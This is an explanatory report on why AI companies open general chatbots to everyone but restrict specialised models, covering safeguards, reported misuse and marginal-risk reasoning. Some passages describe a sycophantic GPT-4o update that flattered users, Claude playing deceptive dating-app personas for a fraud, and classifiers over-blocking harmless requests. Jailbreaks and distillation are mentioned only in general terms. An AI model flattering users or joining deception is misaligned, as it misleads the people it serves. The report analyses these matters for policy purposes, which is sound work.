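# Open access to general chatbots and restricted release of specialised AI models

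## What is opened to everyone, and what is restricted?

AI companies let almost anyone use their general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They keep some other models, and some abilities of the same models, for users they have vetted, because those abilities could also help attackers. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, does both with one model. On 9 June 2026 it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers. The two share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released at launch, describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, some of which Anthropic lifts for Mythos users. Both cost $10 per million input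 tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens, so access to Mythos depends on Anthropic's approval, not on price. Anthropic has updated the pair twice since then. Under the terms in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations working in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

The split exists because some abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The ability to find flaws in a program helps security engineers repair them, but it also helps thieves break in. In biology, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Drug companies want that ability, as would someone trying to design a dangerous virus.

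Safeguards are measures a company uses to limit harmful use. It can train the model to refuse, check who holds an account, monitor what users do, or add a classifier, a separate AI system that inspects requests or answers and blocks or redirects the risky ones. On Fable 5, the classifiers redirect requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older and weaker model. Anthropic tuned them cautiously and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes by harmless requests. Dual use limits what any classifier can do, because it can't tell a defender from an attacker by their words if both send the same request. The company then has to block both, serve both, or find out who is asking. Restricted access takes the last approach and allows only people or organisations approved by the provider or a government to use the model.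 Companies often call this trusted access.

### From internal use to open weights

A company that releases a model decides who may use it and whose computers it runs on. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the field's usual classification of the options. Its author, Irene Solaiman, is a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models on its website. The paper replaces the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels: fully closed, staged release, access through a website, access through a programming interface, downloadable weights and fully open. It bases them on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman treats gating, the selection of users, as a further decision that a developer can combine with several of these levels. For the restricted models of 2026, the two decisions together give five main choices, from internal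 use only to open weights.

When a company restricts a model to internal use, only its staff can work with it, and people outside may not know that it exists. The company sees all use and can change or delete the model at will, but it has to do all the research on it, since nobody else can. Solaiman's examples are Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher, which the public had heard of but could not use.

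A company can also give access only to a few chosen partners, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, in which organisations test their defences with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the programme began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, before it expanded in June. The partners never hold the weights. The provider knows who they are, can watch what they do and can cut one off without affecting the others. The weakness is that the provider must rely on its partners' discipline. Solaiman notes that a provider cannot fully monitor whether users share screens or passwords with people it never approved.

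Some users can apply for restricted access instead of waiting for an invitation, and the company vets them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists two routes, a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers in biology and medicine. Approval may unlock only some of a model's restricted abilities. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, an approved life scientist gets Mythos with safeguards that suit professional research, and every other safeguard stays on. The provider can therefore expand or revoke access to one ability for one profession.

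General availability means that anyone who accepts the terms can use the model, which still runs on the provider's computers. The provider knows far less about its users than it does under vetting, but it keeps its technical control, and Anthropic has used all of it:

- **Monitoring.** At launch the company required 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. By September it was letting eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention, pending a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. How far back a provider can look depends partly on what its customers will accept.
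- **Change.** Anthropic replaced the biology safeguards on Fable 5 after release. It reported that the new ones fired 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology.
- **Withdrawal.** Within weeks of the launch the company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody, and later restored them. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributes the suspension to government directives.

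Open weights end nearly all of this control, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run them on any suitable machine. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer who hosts a model can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The copy keeps the refusals trained into the model, but users can train them away. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Licence terms are a weak substitute for the lost controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

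A provider keeps the same technical powers over a model from internal use to general availability, although it knows its users less and less well. It loses those powers when it releases the weights openly. Shevlane (2022) explains why in *Structured Access*. A model is both a file that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can use, and a provider can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane calls this structured access. It requires controls on use (who, for what purpose, how often) and also on modification and reproduction, because a user able to alter the model could remove the controls on use. An early example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Approved users reached it through a website or a programming interface, and OpenAI sorted their projects into uses it considered generally safe, uses it forbade, such as spam, and uses it judged case by case,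 such as writing social media posts.

Developers had earlier tried publishing part of the information and withholding the rest, but Shevlane's cases show that this works badly for a dual-use tool. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't use the model at all unless they found replacement code online, which restored its full capabilities. In 2019 OpenAI first released only the smaller versions of its language model GPT-2, believing them less capable of producing convincing fake news, but they were also worse at most other things.

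A hosted model's capabilities can still spread through distillation, in which a customer collects the model's answers and trains a rival model on them. The new model may lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers on Fable 5 are also meant to detect distillation.

### A public chatbot is not an open-weight model

Anyone can use ChatGPT, but OpenAI does not release its weights. Users have no copy of the model, and OpenAI can change its behaviour overnight or close their accounts. Solaiman therefore lists ChatGPT under hosted access, which is much less open than downloadable release. "Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights". Özcan and colleagues explain that it traditionally implies that the developer has also published code, data and methods, and that many releases advertised as open leave some of these out.

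The closed product may nevertheless be the easier one to misuse. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, separate availability, whether a developer has released something, from accessibility, whether a given person can actually use it. Anyone may download Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, but running it on one's own hardware takes at least eight specialised processors, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. ChatGPT takes a web browser. (The gap is narrower than those figures suggest, since other companies host open models and charge by the token, and some small open models run on a personal computer.)

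Attackers fall into two broad groups. Many have little skill and need a tool that is easy to reach and answers plain questions. A few have the skill and money to rent hardware, retrain an open model, or spend weeks looking for a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Solaiman and colleagues warn that simple interfaces also serve malicious users with little technical knowledge, and note that people used early versions of ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard to generate malicious code.

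In biology, Anthropic's newer concern is the small number of skilled attackers. The company treated Mythos 5 as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones. In the Anthropic system card, it called the second judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards the model could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift (roughly, help they could not have got elsewhere). Whether a release is safe therefore depends on who might misuse it, since a safeguard that is merely tedious to defeat will probably stop most unskilled people but only delay a funded team.

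### Four things called a restricted model

News reports and company announcements use "restricted model" for products that differ a good deal, and the public loses something different in each case.

One kind of restricted model is a specialist tool that a company trains separately for a single task. In 2020, DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structures of proteins. Shevlane recounts that DeepMind gave biologists its predictions about proteins of the virus behind COVID-19 but built no interface through which they could run the model themselves. When a company holds back a tool like this, the people who lose out are mostly those in the field, who could have used it to study their own questions.

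A company can also adapt a general model to one field with further training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber appears to be such a model. The comparison table that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2 lists GPT-6 Cyber as OpenAI's entry for a cybersecurity test and the general GPT-6 Astra in most of the other rows. This classification is tentative, because GPT-6 Cyber may differ from the public GPT-6 only in what it refuses, in which case it would belong in the same class as Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), in June OpenAI was already giving unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

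Mythos 5 is a general model with safeguards lifted. The public can use the same model under the name Fable, but without its full hacking ability. Anthropic says that Fable performs effectively the same as Mythos in the more than 95% of sessions where no classifier is triggered. On hacking tasks, Fable does about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers in its place.

Anthropic released no public version of Claude Mythos Preview, the general model behind Project Glasswing. This kept it from people who wanted it for accounting or ordinary programming as well as from would-be intruders. In early June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* still gave as the reason that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built robust enough safeguards. Fable 5 went on sale a week later. The two positions may conflict less than their timing suggests, because the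 earlier announcement described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise, and Anthropic said those on Fable 5 were strong but stricter than ideal. By accepting that the classifiers would divert some harmless requests, the company could release Mythos Preview's successor and withhold only certain abilities.

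## Why give everyone access to a general chatbot?

The simplest reason to make general chatbots available to everyone is that people find them useful and pay for them. Anthropic released Fable 5 with stricter safeguards than it wanted because it did not want the public to wait for better ones. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, say they expect AI to help ordinary people make sense of a medical bill, start a small business or care for an ageing parent. They compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural American towns in the 1920s and credit electrification with part of the century's gains in lifespan and income, but they give no measurements of AI's own benefits.

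Anthropic gives a more concrete example from the payments company Stripe, which reported that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of its code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. But Stripe had the model before the public did, so a partner programme would have served it just as well. General availability matters most to people no company would think to invite into such a programme, and there are no figures for them.

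OpenAI, which sells access to its models, also makes the bolder claim that wide use makes AI safer. It gives several arguments for this, some much better than others.

### Learning from real use

Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. In that case, it would learn little about powerful systems from weak ones, and the best preparation was to practise caution early, as it did when it held back GPT-2. It now expects a long series of models, each somewhat more useful than the last. It therefore argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the way to make the next model safe is to learn from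 the current one.

The argument therefore depends on the next model being much like this one, and on the mistakes being small enough to recover from. If a model gains an ability that its predecessor lacked altogether, years of watching the predecessor will not have shown how people misuse that ability.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, raised a related objection about the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that OpenAI's post favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Altman (2026) takes the opposite position in *Our principles*, writing that OpenAI should err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax its limits as evidence comes in. But if the evidence comes only from release, a cautious company will never get any, so it needs some way to learn from real use before it opens a model to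 everybody.

There is no good replacement for very wide use in finding a chatbot's rare faults, because a limited trial will probably miss them. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of turning up even one such reply, while a million conversations would produce about ten.

Testing can also miss common faults. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and by the next day all users had it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Because it ran every copy of the model itself, it was able to change the model's standing instructions that night and start restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about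 a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. In the last stage of training, a company scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes that the new score, combined with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

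OpenAI had run a limited trial, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The trial users seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, although none of them measured sycophancy. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their concerns but decided to trust the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

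The trial missed the model's sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had just trained the model to win. A larger trial would probably have had the same result, since the fault ran through ordinary conversations and even a small group of users must have met it. A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem even in a small trial, as would giving the expert testers more weight. OpenAI's remedies suggest that it agrees. It promised to add such tests and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the user figures look good. It also planned to give some future versions first to volunteers who would comment on them directly.

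OpenAI says it came to recognise how many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. It could hardly have learned this without releasing the chatbot to the public, because testers can judge a model's tone but can't show what millions of people will confide in it.

There is also evidence that developers can learn from real use without releasing a model to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited, monitored use by OpenAI staff exposed faults in a new model that tests had missed, and that the company paused access while it dealt with them. The learning argument is a strong case for putting models to real work before trusting them, but a weaker one for giving them to everyone at once, because what remains to be learned from public use is mainly rare faults and unexpected habits.

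### Defenders, adaptation and power

One argument for open access is that almost every organisation has computers to defend. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that capable models can help organisations of all sizes find weaknesses and respond to attacks. A village school or a small charity will not be on any AI company's list of partners, and may not know such lists exist. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, Fouad Matin, a cybersecurity researcher at OpenAI, objected that nobody should be "picking winners and losers".

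Matin, however, was presenting a restricted product. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* explains that GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model with fewer limits on security work, was available only to vetted users, although OpenAI hoped to verify thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Matin's remark is therefore an argument for giving many vetted users access, rather than for giving access to everyone.

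People who aren't on an approved list get the general chatbot with safeguards that can also block legitimate work. GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model broadly in September 2026 but limited that ability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company conceded the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing holes in their own systems. General access therefore gives a small organisation such as a village school a good deal of help with everyday security, but not the strongest help available.

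OpenAI also argues that society needs time to adapt. Altman writes that society has to contend with, understand and integrate each level of capability, and that technology and society "co-evolve". If companies kept several generations of models to themselves and then released the latest, schools, courts and banks would have to cope with the whole change at once. The evidence is mostly analogy. Altman and Pachocki cite the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seat belts, driving licences and crash tests. The example is fair, but seat belts came decades after cars, and many people died in the meantime. Criminals also adapt to new models, without waiting for budgets or votes, so gradual release helps only if those defending society use the time to prepare.

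OpenAI's most political argument for wide access is that it would spread power. Altman describes two futures, one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which power is decentralised among people, and presents wide access as the route to the second. The Decoder noted that he leaves out a market of many competing providers. OpenAI could give everyone access and still remain a central provider. This is a good objection, because a person with a ChatGPT account can use the model but has no say over it. Altman's argument is stronger as a criticism of selective access, where a few approved firms get a tool that their competitors can't have. Even there he allows for exceptions, since he can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give up some of its users' freedom for resilience.

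### What people have done with public chatbots

Open access also lets in people no company would have approved. The best evidence of what these people do comes from the reports OpenAI and Anthropic publish about accounts they banned. The companies choose which cases to describe, and Anthropic says it picks the most notable and novel ones. The reports therefore show what kinds of misuse occur, but not how common they are.

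Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one of the largest cases, a fraud in which an app studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. The studio told its customers that the service was entirely human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas in conversations with at least 25,000 people, totalling about 2.36 million messages. Claude went along with the deception in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, because each one looked like ordinary role-play and the fraud was visible only from outside the conversation. Anthropic therefore had to examine accounts instead of the text of conversations. Most of the studio's accounts came through networks that resell access to Claude, and Anthropic says that its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts.

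In another case, OpenAI began investigating after a lead from a different company, WhatsApp, where scammers were contacting people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based in the Cambodian city of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for romance, investment and gambling scams. Some members posed as police officers and demanded fines. The scammers' own messages suggest that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. They also mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Some of the people typing the messages may have been victims themselves, since the accounts also held records of workers' debts and references to escape attempts.

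The third case is a lone French-speaking hacker with political motives, who used Claude in the spring of 2026 against European parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets, and stole records of party members and donors. Anthropic says that until recently a campaign of this kind would have needed many skilled operators. The hacker ran the campaign for a month on access keys stolen from paying customers, so a check on the account holder would have identified a customer instead of the hacker. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as other ways the company finds misuse.

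Misuse seems to be growing more serious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the people the company banned were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. The best later figures come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff of 832 accounts the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The study gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat its user posed, the model's part in the work and the harm done or likely. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score.

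These numbers need careful reading because the researchers picked accounts they knew enough about to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. A high score also does not prove that the user needed Claude. Still, the weak link with skill counts against open access because it suggests that unskilled users are no longer reliably harmless.

### What the provider could see and stop

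Because these chatbots ran on the companies' own computers, the companies could see misuse at a stage others never see. A social network usually discovers a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, but Anthropic can sometimes see people planning it and writing the material. It traced about 70 fake news websites, with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, to one account run by a French advertising agency, and removed the account before the sites had many readers. In both fraud cases, the companies banned the accounts and shared what they had learned with other firms.

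Providers see only part of what attackers do, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models, so no single provider sees the whole operation. The dating studio did this. Banned users also come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator returned within days. A ban also can't undo finished work. A consultant used Claude to help build a telephone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Closing the account ended the engineering help, but the system still works because it runs on local computers with other models.

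So general availability is defensible only if the safeguards stop most misuse before anyone has to investigate it. Anthropic doubts that it can rule out every jailbreak on Fable 5 and aims to make the rest slow and costly enough that it can detect them before people use them at scale. That is a sensible standard for a product with many unskilled users. Early results were encouraging. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 went on sale only in June, so attackers had little time to misuse it before that period ended.

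The safeguards also work better against some harms than others. They blocked a researcher's dangerous work on bird flu on Anthropic's stronger models. The researcher was left with the weakest models, which by the company's estimate gave mostly clerical help. The safeguards did almost nothing against the dating fraud, in which no single message looked wrong. A company may decide to accept some fraud that it catches late, because the damage is real but limited and the service is useful to a great many people, but it can't accept the risk of a new pathogen for the same reasons. Anthropic's biology cases were also hard for any classifier to sort, because the same request can serve legitimate or harmful research. The company concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users.

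## What does counterfactual uplift to an attacker mean?

Counterfactual uplift is an attacker's chance of success with the model minus their chance with the baseline alone. The baseline is whatever the attacker could use instead, such as web search, textbooks or older software. If a hacker would break into a network 5% of the time with ordinary tools and 20% of the time with the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Anthropic similarly describes uplift as help towards serious harm that attackers "couldn't have received from other sources". When a company reserves an ability for trusted users, it is judging that the ability would give attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere.

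A model can do much of an attacker's work and still provide almost no uplift. If a chatbot writes an entire scam email for someone who would have written a passable one anyway, the scammer gains only some time.

Time and money matter, so "success" has to mean success by some deadline and within some budget. In the biology and chemistry tests in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), experts tried to get dangerous help from the model and compared it with what the internet alone provided. They found that the model mostly saved time, and Google judged the saving too small to add severe harm. For hacking, Google took more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, asked specialists what each stage had cost, and estimated how much of each stage AI could automate. If attacks become cheaper, attackers who would have run out of money are more likely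 to succeed, and everyone else can attack more often.

### From one attacker to expected harm

To compare release decisions, a company needs the harm added by all attackers together. It can divide them into groups and add up the results:

**Expected added harm = the sum, over all groups, of number of attackers × uplift × harm per success**

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends using expected harm as the basic unit for limits on misuse, and separating the harm that AI adds from the harm that would happen without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes first estimating the risk without language models, from historical rates, past incidents and expert review, and then estimating how much risk the models add. This is easier for ransomware, which is common, than for biological attacks, where Google calls its own estimates highly uncertain because there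 is so little data.

Uplift in this formula is a difference, not a ratio. "Twice as likely to succeed" could mean a rise from one in a million to two in a million, or from 40% to 80%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly points out that a 5% rise in deaths matters far more for heart attacks than for shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a public chatbot raises the chance of success for each of 1,000 unskilled attackers from 0.1% to 0.2%. That doubles their chance, but on average only one more of them succeeds (1,000 × 0.001). Suppose also that a specialised model raises the chance for each of 10 skilled attackers from 5% to 20%, which gives 1.5 extra successes on average (10 × 0.15). The skilled group is a hundredth of the size but adds more successes. It probably also adds far more harm, because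 skilled attackers can go after bigger targets.

If the company vetted users of the specialised model and kept out nine in ten of the skilled attackers, the extra successes would fall from 1.5 to 0.15. Equally good vetting of chatbot users would prevent 0.9 successes, but the company would have to check every member of the public who wanted to use the chatbot.

The figure of 0.15 is optimistic because it assumes that the nine attackers kept out find no substitute and that the one who gets in is no more capable than the rest. Someone able to fool the vetting may well be the most capable of the ten.

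Vetting can also deter or exclude legitimate users, and the attacks they would have stopped should be subtracted from the attacks vetting prevents. In this example, vetting prevents 1.35 successful attacks. Suppose 3,000 security teams would have used the model, each with a 0.1% chance of stopping an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. If vetting excludes or discourages half of them, 1.5 more attacks succeed, and vetting does slightly more harm than good. If it loses only a tenth of them, 0.3 more attacks succeed, and vetting is clearly worthwhile. Vetting also does harm that a count of attacks leaves out. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes the loss of privacy when users must let a provider see their work, and the exclusion of people who can't pay or don't qualify.

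Easier access can also increase the number of attackers. Commey treats casual attackers as a group that grows when access becomes easy, because open release mainly changes how many people with few resources can act. Someone who would never have tried without a chatbot should be included when measuring uplift, with a baseline chance of success of zero. An experiment that gives volunteers a task and measures how well they do will miss this effect, because all the volunteers are asked to try.

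### The marginal-risk framework

Researchers often use the broader term marginal risk, which means the risk a model adds relative to some baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. They wrote about open-weight models, but the steps work for any release. One of their own examples is the use of image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without consent:

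1. **Identify the threat.** Say who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. Here they are mostly individuals or online groups targeting people they know or public figures.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People had long made such pictures with Photoshop, and users of one bot on the messaging app Telegram had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
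3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the pictures, and a nonprofit coordinates removal across several of them.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone has shared the adapted model, others need little skill to use it. There were already real victims.
5. **Ask how easily society can defend itself.** Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can stop their spread, but authorities can act against people who distribute the specially adapted versions or the pictures.
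6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Kapoor and colleagues assume, for instance, that people will go on misusing the models already released, however safe later ones are.

They concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. But they were judging the models of early 2024, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption is hard to rely on now that a model such as GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, so the same six steps could give a different answer today.

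The third and fifth steps address whether better output leads to more harm, which is easy to leave out of an uplift estimate. A model that writes better phishing emails does little harm if spam filters catch them regardless of who wrote them. In that case, an evaluator who judges only the quality of the emails will overstate the danger.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They added that the studies weren't necessarily wrong, only insufficient on their own to show added risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that even a full six-step analysis can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of release. The analysis also misses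 dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### Which baseline?

The main dispute is about what belongs in the baseline. Suppose a company makes five releases, each of which raises attackers' chance of success by 2 percentage points over the one before. Each looks minor compared with the last release, but together they add 10 points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI (for example, by allowing only the technology of 2023), with a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper warns that with a post-AI baseline, each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth in risk if developers keep comparing new models with existing ones.

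Measured uplift can depend heavily on the baseline, so a single comparison can mislead readers. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulating people than a baseline without generative AI, but showed no significant uplift over earlier models.

The pre-AI baseline has the opposite fault, because it can count as a model's uplift help that attackers could already get elsewhere. Suppose attackers succeed 5% of the time without AI, 14% of the time with an open-weight model that anyone can download, and 15% of the time with a new model. The new model's uplift over the pre-AI baseline is 10 percentage points. But if attackers would use the open-weight model instead, withholding the new one lowers their success rate by only 1 point, and still denies the new model to legitimate users.

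Much of this dispute goes away once we recognise that the two baselines answer different questions. A pre-AI baseline measures how much danger AI has added in total, which is what a government needs to know, while a post-AI baseline measures what one release would change. In the example of the five releases, 2 points is a correct measure of each one. The problem is a rule that approves anything under, say, 3 points, because it would approve all five releases and the next five as well. A company can avoid this by judging each release against current alternatives while keeping a running total from a fixed year.

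*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier models or only competitors' models. If the company's own models count, each release makes the next one easier to justify. That justification is weak for a hosted model, since the company could still withdraw the earlier model or strengthen its safeguards. Open weights can't be withdrawn, but the company itself released them, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* rejects the practice of judging one open-weight release against the developer's last.

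### "Attackers can get it anyway"

A company may argue that its own restrictions prevent nothing if a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines what would have to be true for this argument to hold.

The rival's model must be as capable at the harmful task, and its safeguards must be weaker. Both are hard to establish from outside. Even developers struggle to assess their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections although it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them. Attackers must also know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two of these three conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because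 models have different strengths that an attacker can combine. OpenAI's investigators have found attackers using several AI models in one operation.

The argument does succeed in some cases. A chatbot that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds very little. A well-funded team that follows AI closely and can run an open-weight model loses little when a company refuses it access to an equivalent model. In Commey's formula, the amount that release adds to an attacker's expected capability at a given date is the model's usefulness multiplied by the chance that the attacker would still have no substitute. If a criminal group has a 90% chance of finding a substitute within a year, release adds only a tenth of the model's usefulness at the end of that year. For a casual attacker with almost no chance of finding one, release adds nearly all of the model's usefulness.

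Casual attackers are where the argument fails. The baseline for any attacker is what that person would actually have used, not the best tool that exists somewhere. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 unskilled attackers in the earlier example would give up if a famous chatbot refused to help them. Then an equally capable open-weight model that they have never heard of doesn't make the refusal pointless. (How many would really give up is uncertain. The scammers in Poipet used ChatGPT to translate messages, a job that plenty of other tools can do, so they might simply have switched.)

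Companies restrict specialised models largely because of skilled attackers, who are also the people most likely to find a substitute. These restrictions may therefore lose most of their value once a comparable model appears elsewhere, whereas a public chatbot's refusals can keep stopping casual attackers for much longer.

Some critics reject the idea of marginal risk altogether. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* calls it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. The post imagines a virus laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that the existence of other careless laboratories would not excuse it. That is correct, but marginal risk would not excuse it either. Accidents at different laboratories are separate events, so even with ten equally careless laboratories already at work, an eleventh adds about 0.9 percentage points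 to the monthly chance of a pandemic.

The objection is much stronger when several sources of harm overlap. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the same cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill without that mine, even though the mines together caused the illness. Some courts would hold every owner liable. Similarly, three companies with equally dangerous models can each say that an attacker could have used another company's model. The calculation is right for one company acting alone but wrong for a regulator that could restrain all three.

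### How companies choose their baselines

The three leading American developers use an old baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a current one to help decide what to do about it. The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The entries for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft come from Williams and colleagues and describe policies as of October 2025.

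| Company | Baseline for judging danger | Role of rivals' models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For novel chemical and biological weapons, a world with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023 | Can help justify going ahead, with extra disclosure and approval |
| Google | A world without generative AI | One factor in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI | For known biological and chemical threats, the tools available in 2021 | Can justify weaker safeguards, under set conditions |
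| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Unclear; may count as existing tools |
| Meta | Whether the attack would happen without this particular model | Appear to be part of the baseline |
| Microsoft | Tools and information now available | Open-weight models are part of the baseline |

Meta's test is the easiest to pass. If two companies released equally dangerous models, an attacker could use either, so neither model would be essential to the attack and neither would reach the threshold.

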